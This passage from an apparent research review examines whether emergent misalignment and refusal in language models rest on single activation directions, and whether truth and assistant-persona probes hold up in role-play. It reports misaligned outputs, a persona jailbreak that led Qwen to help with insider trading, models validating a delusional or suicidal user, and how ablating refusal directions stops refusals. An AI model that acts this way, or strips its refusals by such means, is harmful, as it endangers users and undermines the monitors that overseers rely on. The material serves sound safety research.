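| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
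| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

These results refute the claim that all misalignment directions in a model are similar. The directions could still have a component in common, because a difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. Suppose a direction's first coordinate represents misalignment and its second represents code format. An advice-trained model might have the direction (1, 0). If a code-trained model's misaligned answers also contain more code than its aligned ones, its direction might be (1, 5). The cosine would be about 0.2, even though both directions have the same misalignment component. Conversely, two advice-trained models may have similar directions partly because their bad answers share a style.

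Rewriting the same medical advice as code alone lowered the cosine to 0.46, which suggests that format matters a great deal. The negative cosines for the aesthetic data are evidence against a shared cone of misalignment directions, in which no cosine could be below zero, but they are small, and format may also have affected them.

Li and colleagues also ablated the directions. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The increase is surprising, because if the code direction were simply unrelated to medical misalignment, ablating it should have had little effect. Perhaps it overlaps with something protective, like the assistant features that OpenAI found, and ablating it removes that protection too.

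The result is a good reason not to assume that a direction from one misaligned model will repair another. But it comes from a single pair of fine-tunes, in a model that was rarely misaligned to begin with. Li and colleagues also don't report the effect of ablating a random direction, or of the reverse test, removing the medical direction from the code-trained model.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. Syed then computed a direction for each by subtracting the original model's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned model's. Misalignment was measured by counting the answers to non-coding questions that contained code or referred to insecure programming. This measure includes harmless answers that contain code and misses harmful answers that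 have nothing to do with programming. Subtracting the direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers, and in three of the four models control directions of the same length had much less effect. The direction therefore has a specific effect, but it may control the habit of writing unrequested code rather than misalignment.

Format also affects how misaligned a model becomes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, putting the same content in code format instead of advice format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on misaligned tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring questions, whatever the subject, than models fine-tuned on misaligned critiques. Changing the task sharply reduced the spread of misalignment even between similar subjects.

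Vetter and colleagues found that the format of web text affected whether fine-tuning on it caused misalignment. They collected documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these human-written documents, paired with suitable prompts, did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%. Documents chosen at random gave 4.0% under the same procedure, so the harmful content mattered as well. Comparing the human-written documents with the generated questions and answers doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the style of model-written text.

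Even the length of the answers can affect how easily a model appears to realign. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o after insecure-code training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when training returned to the bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again.

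Rao and colleagues studied how behaviour changes during training, so their result doesn't directly refute any misalignment direction. It does suggest that such a direction might also reflect answer length, if aligned and misaligned answers differ in length. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one at about step 200 of the first phase, but behaviour did not change at that point, and they saw no such turn in later phases.

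### A shared subspace that includes code

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* largely avoids the problem of format by giving the original chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, the same answer under two system prompts. One prompt describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other describes the same speaker as careful. Because the answer is identical, code format and length can't explain the difference in activations. For each of four subjects, including code, the study keeps the four directions that capture the most of this difference.

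The four subspaces have an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical subspaces), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The code subspace is also largely shared, with 89% of it captured by a core common to all four subjects. The equivalent subspaces for writing style overlap even more, at 0.80, so broad sharing is not special to personas. But only about 18% of the persona core lies within the style core, so the persona result is unlikely to be just an effect of style.

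Removing the subspace from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a structure present before the harmful training can control misalignment. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked most learning from that data rather than just general misalignment.

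The results are also less informative about code-trained models than the overlap suggests. In the study's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, less often than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material (4.5% to 8.0%). The model may represent a reckless author of code and a reckless adviser similarly even if insecure-code training doesn't use that similarity. Because the shared structure has several dimensions, it is stronger evidence for convergence on a subspace than on a single direction.

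### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether misalignment weakens with distance from the training data. They used 822 real user prompts, chosen because a model told to be evil had given harmful answers to them. A judge model scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73. For the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

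Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before calculating this correlation, which makes distance look like a better predictor for individual prompts than it is. Averaging removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If that variation is random, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would become about −0.73 across groups of 20. The reported figures also use the best layer for each model, although the pattern appears across many layers.

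Some of the trend may come from how open-ended the prompts were. With the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data did not have this confound. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning predict which questions it will later answer badly, so the general idea does not depend on one measure of distance.

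A decline with distance is compatible with a single direction. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation h according to

h′ = h + s(d) v

where v is a fixed misalignment direction and s(d) is a strength that falls as the distance d grows. Prompts far from the training data would then produce less harm, although every change would be along v. Distance can explain where misalignment appears, but we need to compare the changes themselves to find out whether they share a direction. Zhang and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the changes that fine-tuning made on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, which suggests that some of the same structure is at work in both.

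Li and colleagues also use distance to argue that a fine-tuned model has not simply acquired an evil persona. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the original models, which were given either a system prompt to act evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between evil and distance from the insecure-code data in each case.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
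|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | 0.429 |

The averages differ clearly, but the effect of the evil system prompt varied widely between models. It produced as strong a decline as fine-tuning did in Olmo and a strong trend in the opposite direction in Gemma, so its near-zero average doesn't mean that a prompted persona is equally evil everywhere. The prompt differed clearly from fine-tuning in every model except Olmo. The eight evil examples differed from fine-tuning in all four models, and in Olmo they made answers more evil as distance grew.

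The results are evidence against the idea that a fixed evil character replaces the assistant in every context, but not against the persona selection model, which allows the persona to depend on context.

Distance failed to predict the effects of paraphrasing a prompt or adding random tokens to it. The direction that Li and colleagues fitted instead, w, predicts the fine-tuned model's evil scores from the original model's activations:

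predicted evil = (x − μ) · w

Here x is the original model's activation and μ is the average activation over the training data. For three fine-tuned models, the predictions correlated with evil at 0.53 to 0.75 after random tokens were added, and at 0.33 to 0.42 after paraphrasing. Correlations for the usual misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across the same tests. The comparison somewhat favours the new direction because the researchers fitted it to graded evil scores, but their best predictor is still linear.

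### Eight kinds of misaligned behaviour

Most of these studies reduce misalignment to one score, which could make different kinds of harm look like a single trait. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that separates it into eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the training subject. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

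Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5, which means that the behaviour increased by half of the amount still possible.

The misalignment rate on the usual test, which uses eight open-ended questions, tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ. It was less informative about which behaviours had changed, leaving about 40% of the variance in the eight-part profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Insecure code scored zero on that test when averaged over the eight models, but discrimination rose by 0.18. One maths dataset also scored zero, but deception rose by 0.31.

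If fine-tuning only moved a model different distances along one direction, two copies of that model with the same overall misalignment should have similar profiles. The benchmark's pairs do not test this cleanly, because many compare two different models, which could respond differently to the same kind of internal change. The differences between datasets are more relevant, because each dataset's average covers the same eight models. They suggest that training data affects the kind of misalignment as well as the amount.

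Some of these changes may have causes other than misalignment. A model that has become less competent will give more false answers, and Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest overall increase in misaligned behaviour, also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much a profile varies between runs, and they did not compare the models' activations. Future work could extract a direction for each of the eight behaviours and check whether steering along one changes the other seven.

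### What "one direction" can still mean

The claim that misalignment has a single direction is most defensible for copies of one chat model fine-tuned on data in a similar format. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 share 64% of their squared length, so a monitor built from one advice-trained model has a good chance of working on another. Even here, "one direction" means a useful common component. The remaining 36% could include differences such as that between a sarcastic adviser and one who plays down risks, for which Wang and colleagues found separate features.

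The misalignment directions in advice-trained and code-trained models may still share a smaller common component. To test this, researchers could extract a direction from a code-trained model using only misaligned and aligned prose answers of the same length. They could then ablate that direction in an advice-trained model, do the reverse, and compare both results with ablating random directions. If the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed near zero and neither ablation reduced misalignment, Li and colleagues' case for separate directions would be much stronger. If both ablations reduced it, differences in answer format would probably explain most of the disagreement.

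The claim that different model families share a direction is much stronger, and harder to test because the families have different activation spaces. Syed fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each of the others' to transfer the insecure-code direction. In six of the 12 pairings, subtracting the transferred direction reduced the number of answers containing code by 13 to 46 out of 115. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the transferred one, often reduced it about as much. The models were therefore sensitive to being disturbed, and the reductions are not evidence that they share a misalignment direction. For now, a developer who wants to monitor a new model would do better to extract directions from that model, using several kinds of harmful data, than to transfer a single direction from another.

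## How many directions refusal needs

Refusal is the most closely studied test of whether a behaviour has a single direction. Refusals are easy to recognise, and chat models readily produce both refusals and ordinary answers to compare. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that adding a single direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and that removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Later work has found other directions that do the same, as well as kinds of refusal that the usual direction barely affects.

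### The smallest number that works

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat the number of directions as something to measure. They take k directions at a time and calculate two scores. S_add(k) is the share of answers that show the behaviour after the researchers add the directions, and S_abl(k) is the share that no longer show it after they remove them. Incoherent answers count as failures in both. A behaviour has a steering dimensionality of t if neither score falls as k rises to t:

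S_add(k + 1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k + 1) ≥ S_abl(k), for k < t

and if more directions make almost no difference after that:

S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t), for k ≥ t

Suppose that removing one, two, three and five directions stopped a behaviour in 40%, 75%, 90% and 91% of answers, and that adding them gave similar figures. The steering dimensionality would be three. The definition also requires reliable control, because a score that stayed at 10% for any number of directions would satisfy both formulas even though the directions had little effect.

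Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For harmful requests, one direction was enough to induce and suppress refusal in both models, and more directions added little. Several different directions worked about equally well. All three methods of extracting directions worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. This failure is unsurprising because the method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is the usual refusal direction, before computing the directions of greatest variation.

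The team also studied refusal on instruction, as when a user asks how nuclear fission differs from fusion but the prompt tells the model to refuse every request. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal. In Llama, the benefit of adding directions levelled off at about three, and removing them had little effect. In Qwen, removing directions changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The directions from harmful requests did little to stop refusal on instruction either.

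Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal has a much richer geometry in ordinary contexts. However, they also extracted the two sets of directions differently. For harmful requests, they recorded activations at the end of the request, before the model answered. For ordinary contexts, they recorded them at the end of the answer, after the model had refused or complied. The directions from ordinary contexts may therefore represent a finished refusal rather than the decision to refuse. A fairer comparison would record activations at the end of the same question, with and without the instruction to refuse.

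A model that refuses because it was instructed to may also be mostly following instructions, much as it would be if instructed to answer in French. To stop such refusals, researchers might have to remove the content of the instruction, and they would learn little about refusal in general from the number of directions this takes.

For harmful requests, a single direction already controls nearly every answer, so the scores have no room to rise. A steering dimensionality of one therefore means that one direction is enough, but the test can't show how many others would also have worked.

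### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions by optimising directly for the two conditions described earlier, on adding a direction and on removing it. They found concept cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by measuring how well each of 256 randomly drawn directions from it worked.

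Every direction in a cone should, by definition, control refusal, but the weakest directions became less effective as the researchers added dimensions, especially in small models. Five is therefore a rough upper figure for the cones they found. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four didn't help. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more room for distinct directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

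The edges of a cone are perpendicular, but they may still belong to one mechanism. Suppose layer 5 writes along direction r, and layer 10 reads r and writes along a perpendicular direction v. Removing r at layer 5 will then also weaken v at layer 10. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect between the usual difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

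They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other unchanged at every layer examined. If x is the normal activation at a layer and x₋μ is the activation there when the researchers remove direction μ throughout the model, then for a direction λ

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ)

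and the same must hold with λ and μ swapped. The researchers found several directions that approximately met this condition, and each affected refusal much more than a random direction did. The effect became weaker with each further direction they found, either because the search became harder or because the supply was running out.

In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions at once had a steadily larger effect, and removing four worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the mechanism. The results are also compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, since removing the difference in means alone worked better than removing up to three of the independent directions.

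In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse disguised harmful requests and compared its activations before and after. They split the linear part of the change into components along perpendicular directions. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers. Later layers needed more directions, with the number peaking around the 20th of 32 layers.

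The largest component predicted refusal well in later layers. Smaller ones responded to features of the request, such as a hypothetical story or an invitation to play a role. The best of the first 100 components at each layer predicted refusal about as well as the usual refusal direction, although all 100 were nearly perpendicular to it. Some success by luck is likely when picking the best of 100, but the same search failed when Pan and colleagues used components of the trained model's activations instead of the change. They suggest that the usual refusal direction is a sum of several safety features. The fact that these components predict refusal doesn't show that each can control it.

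### Refusals for different reasons

A model can also refuse because a question is incomplete, because it lacks the ability to help, or because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

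Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested 200 requests, half of which the model should have refused, chosen so that the original model got half of each kind wrong. After steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should have refused and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction was added. Rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower steering strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which barely changed how often an older Qwen model refused.

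The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to answers stressing that the model was not human. The direction from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions led to moral judgements.

Removing directions showed clearer differences between the categories. Without the direction for refusing harmful requests, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. In a test that mixed all the categories, removing one category's direction usually left most refusals in place, while removing a single direction built from all 11 stopped most of them. Removing the safety direction had a much smaller effect in the mixed test than the first result would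 suggest, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the combined direction's effect suggests that the categories share something that matters for refusal.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this common part. They found a small core of features active across many kinds of refusal, and a longer tail of features specific to a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Different mixtures of the same core features could explain why the directions have different angles but similar effects.

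Mistaken refusals seem to share less of this structure. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as translating a question about making a poisonous gas. The direction for mistaken refusals varied from task to task, and its average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the general refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals less than it reduced appropriate ones.

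Maskey and colleagues also report that mistaken refusals need more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in their activations. This is weaker evidence that refusal itself has more dimensions, because the mistaken refusals came from several different tasks. Translation and code-breaking prompts produce different activations whether or not the model refuses, which adds to the variance. The variation in the directions is more relevant, since each direction comes from comparing refused and answered prompts.

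### Ignorance and safety

Most of these comparisons use requests that differ in subject and wording as well as in the reason for refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced these extra differences by writing 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, the model should refuse one request because it can't know the answer, such as a question about something fictional, and another because an answer would be harmful or invade someone's privacy. The other two are nearly identical to these, but the model should answer them. Subtracting the activations for the answerable requests from those for the matching refused requests gives one direction for refusals from ignorance and one for refusals on safety grounds.

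Son and colleagues used three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the values for the 11 categories, perhaps because matching removed differences in subject and wording. Choosing the layer with the highest similarity also raises the figure.

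The team then split each direction into a shared part and a remainder, and found that the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers sound like additional evidence for a shared mechanism, but they follow directly from the cosine. The shared part lies along the line halfway between the two directions, so if the cosine is c, the lengths have to be

shared part = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

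Even two perpendicular directions would each have a shared part of 0.71 by this definition, so a shared part of 0.95 does not mean that the two kinds of refusal are 95% the same. A cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 still indicates substantial overlap.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, about as accurate as on safety refusals. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance was 95% to 96% accurate on those, but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusal relies more on the part the two kinds share. Another possible explanation is that many of the unanswerable requests mention things that don't exist, so the second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it recognise harmful requests.

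Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects refusal and then a reason for it. In the final layers, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two refusal directions separates words about current availability from words about law and privacy. In the examples they show, adding the part specific to each kind of refusal changed the model's stated reason to match. This fits the work on 11 categories, where the choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused.

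### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request it represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing how harmful it judges the instructions to be.

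The usual difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can mix a direction for judging harm with one for refusing, so the number of directions depends partly on whether researchers count the judgement of harm as part of refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in gpt-oss. It also finds that refusal follows harm in two of its four models and moral content more broadly in a third, while the fourth is unclear. The evidence for gpt-oss, one of the first two, is only correlational.

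Zhong and Li found that the directions for refusal and for a compliant persona interact, although they are not opposites. Their cosine is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona's strong effect on refusal is unlikely to come mainly from cancelling the refusal direction.

### Why one direction can suffice without being the only one

A two-dimensional example shows how most of these results can be true together. Suppose that refusals of type A move the activation to (2, 0), while refusals of type B move it to (0, 2), starting from (0, 0) for a request that the model would answer. The mean direction, scaled to length one, is (1, 1)/√2. The projection of (2, 0) on it is √2, so removing the mean direction gives

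(2, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, −1)

The result has length √2, about 71% of the original length of 2. Removing the whole two-dimensional subspace leaves (0, 0).

Whether the remaining 71% matters depends on how later layers use it. The table compares two simple rules for when the model refuses.

| Rule | Original activation (2, 0) | Without the mean direction (1, −1) | Without both dimensions (0, 0) |
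|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the two coordinates add up to more than 0.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse if either coordinate is more than 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Under the rule based on the sum, removing one direction is enough to stop both types of refusal, even though the types are perpendicular. The difference between the coordinates could still determine the model's stated reason for refusing. Under the rule based on either coordinate, stopping both types requires removing both dimensions. Adding directions doesn't distinguish these rules, because moving (0, 0) far enough along either coordinate, or along the mean, causes a refusal under both. Similar results from steering with 11 directions are therefore weak evidence that refusal has only one dimension.

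The success of the combined direction in Joad and colleagues' work seems to fit the sum better. If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5, their average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each one, and removing that average would leave 67% of each direction's length. Yet removing the combined direction stopped most refusals. Much of what remained was probably not needed for the decision to refuse, though it may have affected the style.

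Two perpendicular directions can each control the same refusal. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 2), and the model refuses if the coordinates add up to more than 3. Removing either coordinate lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the model answers. Adding 4 to either coordinate of a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Each direction can induce and suppress refusal alone, so the steering dimensionality is one, but neither direction is unique. Wang and colleagues' result for harmful requests is therefore compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones.

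Some evidence also suggests that different refusal directions act through the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how refusal vectors obtained by different methods affect a model's answers. The vectors worked through functionally similar circuits, and about 10% of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce most of the effect.

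Training can change how many directions must be suppressed before a model stops refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary chat models have several refusal features, but that suppressing one is enough to stop refusal. They trained models in rounds to develop backup refusal directions. In each round, they identified a refusal direction, blocked it and all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

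After ten rounds, Llama 3 8B complied with only 1% of harmful requests even when the researchers removed all ten directions. They also trained a version in which each round blocked only the newest direction. That model also learned several directions that could each cause refusal, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests once all ten were gone. The number of directions therefore depends partly on training, and a count from one chat model may not hold for another.

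The first model must also have had a way of refusing that the ten directions did not capture. Its activations on harmful requests had almost no component along the last five directions, and Coalson and Hong suspect that it learned to refuse through non-linear mechanisms in the later rounds. If so, no number of linear directions would fully describe how it refuses.

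## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the role or conversation changes

Researchers usually extract a direction from short prompts that a model answers in its own voice, then want to use it in long conversations where the model may be playing someone else. Its scores can mislead there in two ways. Suppose a direction for factuality gives the true answer to a question a score of 3 and the false answer −2. A conversation might lower both scores by 4, to −1 and −6. A monitor that treats everything below zero as false would then misjudge the true answer, but a new threshold would fix this because the true answer still scores higher. The activations have shifted along the direction, but its meaning hasn't changed. If the conversation instead swapped the scores, giving the true answer −2 and the false one 3, no threshold would help, and the direction might no longer represent factuality.

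### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how far chat models move along the Assistant Axis during ordinary conversations. This axis runs from the average role-played character to the default assistant. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user. Each pair of models had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, which were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI.

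Gemma, Qwen and Llama stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding or writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well away from the assistant end, whichever model played the user. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Technical questions and requests for practical instructions kept them near the assistant end.

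The model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. Lu and colleagues turned each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. The embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next answer (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The lower figure is unsurprising, because that movement also depends on the previous message, and successive messages tend to be alike.

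Because a model's position depends on the latest message, it can also return to the assistant's range after leaving it. In one test, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave out unethical information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's position was back in the assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

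Some of the movement may come from the topic rather than the character. An answer about grief uses different words from an answer about code, whichever character is speaking, and the projection could reflect that difference. But position does carry some information about behaviour, since it explained about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers in the earlier experiment where Qwen played a role before receiving a harmful question.

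Activation capping had worked well against persona jailbreaks, and Lu and colleagues also tried it on conversations that had gone wrong without a jailbreak. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

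These are only a few conversations, and the researchers also used them to check their capping settings. Real users would have responded differently to the capped answers. Capping also acts below a threshold close to the assistant's average position, so it must slightly alter many ordinary answers. Still, pushing the models toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis had its usual effect late in emotional conversations, which is modest evidence that the axis keeps its meaning there.

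### When true and false answers change places

The clearest evidence that a direction does not always keep its meaning comes from experiments, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, that Lampinen and colleagues published in January 2026. Their probe is a logistic regression that separates right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, where "yes" was right about as often as "no". The researchers filled in the answers and took the activations from the answer word. They held back 10% of a set of general questions for testing.

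To follow the probe through a conversation, they calculated a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

In the one-question example above, the margin starts at 3 − (−2) = 5. If both scores fall by 4, it is still −1 − (−6) = 5, so shifting both scores equally along the direction can't make the margin negative. If the original scores swap instead, the margin becomes −2 − 3 = −5.

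In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example answers followed, one of which said that all the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical versus unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared, less cleanly, in Qwen3 14B.

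The probe may simply have learned to recognise the answer that the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to its training data and labelled them by what was true. The new probe learned to favour true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

The new probe still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same in both, while the margin on questions about the topic of conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed too:

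| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science, before and after either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The consciousness questions are the weaker evidence because some of them ask about "you". If the model is playing a conscious character, "yes" may be the right answer when it is asked whether it has experiences. This objection applies less to the chakra conversation.

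The researchers replayed existing scripts of the two conversations as though Gemma had written its side of both, and a live version of the consciousness conversation gave similar results. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the model took each side. Stories had much less effect. The margins barely moved after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with its own name. The content of the text evidently matters less than whether the model has been speaking in the role.

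When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the reversal weakened and the margin moved substantially back toward the true answers, though not above zero. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding it with no earlier conversation made Gemma more likely to answer yes, as expected. After the chakra conversation the effect reversed and "no" became more likely, but after the consciousness conversation the effect was roughly normal. The experiment doesn't show that steering along the factuality direction would reverse, because that direction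 came from a later token.

Context can shift a sentence's position along a truth direction even without role-play. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests three probing methods on four models and reports that even irrelevant context has a sizeable effect on this position. This is a reason to expect some noise in any conversation, though a shift is less serious than a reversal.

### Falsehoods that a character would believe

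A role can also change a model's answers while barely changing the truth reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote two sets of statements that are false by modern standards, one that the character would have believed and one that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

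The researchers trained a probe on 1,600 plain statements, half of them true, and rescaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then gave the models characters in several ways, including system prompts, examples in the conversation, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, uses DPO to make the model prefer answers in character, then fine-tunes it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they trained emergently misaligned models.

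They checked behaviour by writing a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and having the user ask whether it was sure, since many experts disagree. In another test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the false claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
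| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

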